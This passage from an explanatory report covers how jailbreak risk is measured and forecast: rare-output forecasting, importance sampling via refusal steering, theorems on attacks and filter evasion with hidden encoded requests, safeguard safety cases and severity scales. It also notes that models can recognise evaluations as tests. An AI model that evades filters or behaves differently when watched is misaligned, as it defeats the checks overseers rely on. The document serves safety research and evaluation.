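One prompt in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and c and b come from a line fitted to the ten values. The idea draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed version of the probabilities.

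In an invented example, the one-in-100 prompt elicits a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the one-in-1,000 prompt does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the probability will be about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 prompt and about 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 prompt. A model that gave no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts could then receive a prompt in wider use that elicits one about once in 60 tries.

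Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. Some were much further off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of the highest ten, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for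 the simpler method. This is an important safety advantage because low forecasts give false reassurance.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, although an answer can contain the right keyword without being useful.

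The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a popular service handles billions of messages. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were in the sample. More importantly, the method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. So although it can compensate for a small sample, it can't account for types of attack that the test left out.

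Measuring low elicitation probabilities is expensive, because a tester who samples answers to a prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually see only refusals. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They shift a model's activations away from refusal, using Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, and sample from this less safe version. They then correct for the change:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

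The sum runs over k sampled answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, so 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

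To check the estimates, the researchers also sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

Some of these successes may be false alarms by the judge, which add up over so many attempts. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rare on Olmo's answers, but they may have been more common on Llama's.

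Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts to forecast the worst cases among the rest, and the forecasts were close. If they divided the prompts individually, as their description suggests, both groups would have contained versions of the same request, making the worst cases much easier to forecast than a new kind of attack. Their method also requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

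### A proof about rare behaviour

Some researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks must exist, however many tests a model has passed. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start by describing a model's probabilities as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the user has written anything. Training may make α extremely small. The theorem states that if α is above zero and certain conditions hold, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋ does. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

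(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of P₋, and β measures how easily the two components can be distinguished using one sentence.

The proof works because a prompt changes the weights of the two components:

new odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

The second factor is large if the prompt is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, so a few sentences can outweigh a tiny α. For example, if α is one in 100 million and β is 6, three sentences bring the components to roughly even odds. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, an attacker would need only two or three more sentences. Wolf and colleagues therefore conclude that reducing a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to attack.

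The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts for the original. For agreeableness, a personality trait, they predicted from the fitted values that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, which was close to what they observed. Adding a system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

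Besides a probability above zero, the theorem requires that P₋ keep behaving badly after every possible prompt and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Qi and colleagues trained a model to break off harmful answers partway, and a model that had learned this thoroughly might have no component that always behaves badly. The paper that proves the theorem also shows that if β shrinks as the prompt grows, the required prompt length can increase faster than the formula predicts. Many-shot jailbreaking may be closer to this case, since each added example has less effect than the one before.

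An attacker also has to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues made theirs with a fine-tuned copy of the target, which is easy with an open model but not with a closed one. They measure bad behaviour only in the model's next sentence, which is enough for an insult or a prejudiced remark. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs many pages of correct instructions, and the theorem doesn't show that the bad component could write them. The theorem also covers only the language model, so a classifier might still block the prompt.

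### A proof about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines those outer defences. Its main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. The filter must run much faster than the model, can't see the model's internals while in use, and must let harmless prompts through. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, the paper shows how to construct a model and a set of harmful prompts such that no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

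The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a long time to solve even with many computers in parallel, although the person who makes one has a shortcut. An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted request looks like a string of random digits, which the attacker uses to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The specially built model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

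A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. By contrast, a person has to be able to read instructions for making a bomb, so a capable filter usually can too, unless the attacker has asked the model to encode them.

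Both theorems prove only that such models can exist, not that today's models are like this. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Still, an outsider with an ordinary account cannot make a company's model decode hidden messages that it was never built to decode. The construction is a more realistic concern if the developer doesn't trust the model, or if someone has tampered with its training.

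However, Wei and colleagues' experiments with encoded requests showed that a filter that uses little compute can be less capable than a model that uses much more. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both use classifiers that read a model's activations. Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't apply to these classifiers, but they may still miss some jailbreaks.

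Neither paper estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on a real commercial system. A jailbreak that takes a skilled team six months to find, and that the developer blocks after a week, supports the claim that jailbreaks exist as much as one that anybody can copy from a forum. Most attackers have limited money and skill, and risk losing their accounts with each attempt. Wolf and colleagues mention a possible defence based on the theory. Because better training lengthens the prompt an attack needs, a limit on prompt length could in principle stop the attack. For Llama 2, however, the limit would have had to be about three sentences, which is too short for most uses of a chatbot.

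## From jailbreak findings to an estimate of risk

A jailbreak does no harm until someone uses it. An attacker has to find one, keep using it without losing access, get correct answers that go beyond what other tools offer, and act on them. If N people a year try, and p₁ to p₅ are the chances of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, the expected number of extra attacks a year is

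N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a damaging cyberattack.

| Input | Invented value | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year (N) | 1,000 | Account monitoring and crime records |
| Obtain a working jailbreak (p₁) | 20% | Red-teaming |
| Use it for long enough without losing access (p₂) | 25% | Tests of bans and fixes |
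| Get correct and complete answers (p₃) | 40% | Tests of the jailbroken model's ability |
| Get decisive help that no other tool would have given (p₄) | 10% | Comparisons with other models, and trials with people |
| Carry out the attack and cause harm (p₅) | 5% | Specialists in the type of attack |

The five chances multiply to one in 10,000, so the model would add an expected 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years.

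Red-teaming supplies only some of the inputs to this calculation. Testers can measure how many hours or dollars a jailbreak takes, but p₁ also depends on how many attackers would spend that much. Testers can help estimate p₂ by attacking a service that closes accounts and fixes jailbreaks during the test, and p₃ by checking whether the answers are right, as the researchers who measured the jailbreak tax did. They learn almost nothing about N, p₄ or p₅, so more red-teaming would not narrow the uncertainty that comes from those three. If the true values of all three were three times the estimates, the model would add 2.7 attacks a year. If they were a third of the estimates, it would add one attack in about 270 years.

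The inputs also affect one another. If someone posted a universal jailbreak on a forum, p₁ could rise from 20% to nearly 100%, and the publicity might also increase N. People skilled enough to find a jailbreak are probably better than average at carrying out an attack, so a p₅ estimated from all 1,000 people would be too low.

### The AI Security Institute's principles

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute published five principles for organising evidence about safeguards. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards prevent attackers from accessing the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as new jailbreaks appear.

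Next, the developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and asks third parties to collect or assess some of it. It also plans regular reassessments, since safeguards that work at launch may fail later. Finally, it explains in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and asks outsiders to critique the explanation.

These steps don't establish how strong the safeguards have to be. A developer who learns that experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's May 2025 post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, addresses this question with an example safety case.

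A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not give much dangerous help even without safeguards, much as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous abilities and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low. Jailbreak findings matter mainly to control cases, since these depend on the safeguards working.

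### Turning testers' hours into attackers' costs

The institute's example is a control case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that the expected harm from the model with safeguards stays below a threshold.

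Specialists write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps towards a particular harm. Red-teamers try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The results give a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines and extends these curves to estimate E(r), the time the safeguards would add for an attacker getting answers to r requests.

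To convert this delay into risk, the developer needs specialists to estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers invest. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model, and the difference is the added risk. (In the formula for the world without the model, the paper prints the success curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake, since it defines a separate curve for that case.)

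The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day. An attacker who would have needed 60 days with the unguarded model, and who loses 40 days to the safeguards, reaches the same chance of success after 100 days.

In the invented example below, the safeguards make any amount of progress take twice as long, so someone gets as far in 180 days with the guarded model as in 90 days with the unguarded one.

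| Attacker gives up after | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 180 days | 5 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The unguarded model adds about 0.8 successful attacks a year, and the guarded one adds 0.125, or one every eight years. Most of the reduction comes from attackers who give up within 90 days. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the damage per attack and the risk threshold.

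If the delay is long enough, the formula can give an attacker a lower chance of success with the guarded model than with no model. A real attacker would then stop using the model, so the developer should count the added risk as zero rather than negative.

### Bans, fixes and the month to respond

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their totals. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and specialists adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

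The test needs a different adjustment to account for fixes. The imagined developer retrains its model and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. An attacker with other work to do on the project may benefit from only a few answers a day, so a fix could arrive before the jailbreak has helped much. A tester, however, could use the same jailbreak on the whole set of requests before the next update. The developer therefore applies fixes during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If successful jailbreaks are too rare to test the fixes properly, the developer can give variations of one jailbreak to several testers and see how far each gets.

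Red-teaming continues after launch, and testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If they find something that would push the estimated risk over the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly appeared and that the developer could not fix. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to use the model's help.

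### Where the safety case is weakest

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt an attack, but a well-publicised jailbreak might attract many more attempts. It also assumes that causing harm takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such threats to future work. Cyberattacks can be this fast. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only hours to break into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

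Much of the argument rests on specialists' opinions. In the outline of the case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence given that the test requests are representative and that the risk model's assumptions are cautious. Specialists also estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and the final result is directly proportional to both. The researchers describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. They also warn that choosing the most pessimistic value for every parameter could lead a developer to raise constant false alarms.

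The safety case covers only novices, so it leaves out groups like the state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025. Even for novices, the strongest published cost estimates may not be reassuring. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 above $14,200, but a novice in the safety case could have twice that much to spend.

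Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of their evidence was that the models of the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models such as GPT-5.2 now recognise nearly all traditional evaluations as tests, so a developer making this argument would need newer evidence.

A safety case for one version of a service may not apply to another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that companies may offer the same model with different safeguards to different groups of customers or on different platforms. GovAI recommends assessing each major version separately.

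### Whether layers of safeguards fail together

If the layers of safeguards around a model failed independently, a developer could multiply their failure rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%. But suppose 1% of attacks use a trick that gets past each layer 90% of the time. If each layer missed about 9% of the other attacks, it would still miss 10% overall, but about 0.8% of attacks would get past all three. An attacker who knew the trick would succeed 73% of the time.

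Such shared weaknesses are likely because developers often build layers in similar ways. Anthropic generated the training examples for its first input and output classifiers from a single constitution, so both could miss a danger it left out. A false story about the user's job could mislead both the model and a classifier that reads the same conversation. Attackers also look for inputs that get past every layer, so the failure rate on a random set of attacks can be much lower than the failure rate against these attackers.

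Extra layers can still help a great deal. When Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks from Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that had succeeded despite the input classifier. However, the attacks were static, and an attacker who adapted to both classifiers might do better.

Layers of defense that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer weaknesses. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers got past Claude's refusals by giving it a false context, but Anthropic's monitoring later detected suspicious activity. A refusal depends on how the model interprets the conversation, while a monitoring team can also look at patterns across many conversations and accounts.

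Some layers depend on others to work. In the safety case, the developer bans users after repeated suspicious requests, so an attacker whose requests never look suspicious avoids both the classifiers and the bans. Clymer and colleagues account for this by adding ban time only when a tester's behaviour would have caused a ban. Multiplying separate failure rates for bans and classifiers would wrongly treat the two as independent.

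The most direct evidence comes from attacking the complete system, as OpenAI and the AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6, because the result reflects any weaknesses the safeguards share. But the institute says testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. GovAI also finds that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A developer who has tested the layers separately should assume that some attacks will get past several of them at once.

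### Two scales for the severity of a jailbreak

A full risk model takes months to build, but a developer who receives a jailbreak report must quickly decide how urgently to act. Companies rate conventional software security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its July 2026 draft scale for jailbreaks on CVSS and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

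The draft covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) by adding up scores on four axes, and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Capability gain measures how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools would, and breadth measures how many distinct tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

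If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which scorers may raise but not lower. They might raise it for a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, or one that has produced a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw today scores 0, because every security scanner already detects it. The jailbreak would have received a higher severity rating if the model had found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could.

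In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the framework also covers cyber jailbreaks and that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime.

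| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily attackers can find and use it | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Final rating | 0 to 4 | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each of the four components from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets a 3 for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task without redesign, and a 0 if it works on only one specific action or target. It gets a 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack, and a 3 for ease of discovery if anyone can look it up. The score for capability gain also limits how much the other scores can affect the final rating.

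As Tom's Hardware describes it, the capability gain scale uses a different baseline at each end. A 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, while a 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. It is unclear how to score a jailbreak that fully restores the abilities of a model only slightly better than existing tools.

An older score from the security group 0DIN shows why capability gain matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

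score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of companies affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works, and F is the fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity. The formula has no term for uplift, so a jailbreak that produced only common knowledge could still get a high score.

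Adding scores can account for steps from jailbreak to harm that multiply, provided each extra point stands for the same proportional increase in risk. Anthropic intends its levels to be roughly exponential, but checking whether the points work this way would require comparing the ratings with harm that jailbreaks have actually caused.

The harm also depends on what the model is connected to. Kumari cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a basic chatbot and a serious problem in an agent that can access a company's customer records.

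### Who sets the baseline and who scores

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, so the choice of those tools can determine the score. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably have scored 0 based on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. It might not have scored 0 if the scorer had tested it on harder targets.

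A moving baseline makes sense for measuring what one jailbreak adds. But attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to break, so every poorly guarded model lowers the rating of jailbreaks in better-guarded ones. If several companies release equally dangerous models and each uses the others as its baseline, all their jailbreaks could score 0, even though the models together have made attacks much easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. A second rating against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would show whether the total danger was growing.

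Developers have an interest in low scores, since a serious rating could delay a release or bring in the government. Anthropic invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it reviews itself. Its rule against lowering the final level offers some protection, but a scorer who wants a low rating can still give low scores on the four axes. Researchers have the opposite incentive when a higher rating brings a larger reward. Even honest scorers may disagree, as Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers did when they rated attacks on a five-point scale.

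The Forum is not neutral either. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that it is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies have the technical knowledge to write a workable scale, but they would be rating their own products. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member.

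An outside organisation could do the scoring. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public evaluations in its Frontier Hazard Tracker itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. These protections are useful, but the company also does private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The tracker compares models, so someone would still have to rate individual jailbreaks.

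Developers have even less basis for estimating risk outside cybersecurity. GovAI says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It sketches a set of "safeguard levels" that would rate a whole deployment instead of a single jailbreak, using combined evidence about the model, access controls and monitoring.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that some claims for red-teaming "verge on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They objected to using red-teaming, as publicly defined, as an answer to every possible risk. They accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private.

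President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition of the term did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who besides the developers should take part or how to manage the risks they found. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers with limited time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated ones may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues also analysed public comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. They concluded that public discussion of red-teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

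Red-teaming finds faults that developers can fix, such as the software error that testers exposed in Anthropic's bounty. A fix removes an attack that had worked, though it doesn't make the model unbreakable. If developers keep fixing these faults, attackers have to spend more time or money finding new attacks. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from red-teaming.

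Both sides could be right about different red-teaming exercises. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers decide before a test how much risk is acceptable, and afterwards say who will fix the problems and how they will check the fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have done poorly on the last point because the institute could not check the final version of its safeguards. The test may well have made the model safer, but the public had no independent evidence that it did. A developer could answer the charge more convincingly by announcing before the test which results would delay a release, then publishing the results.
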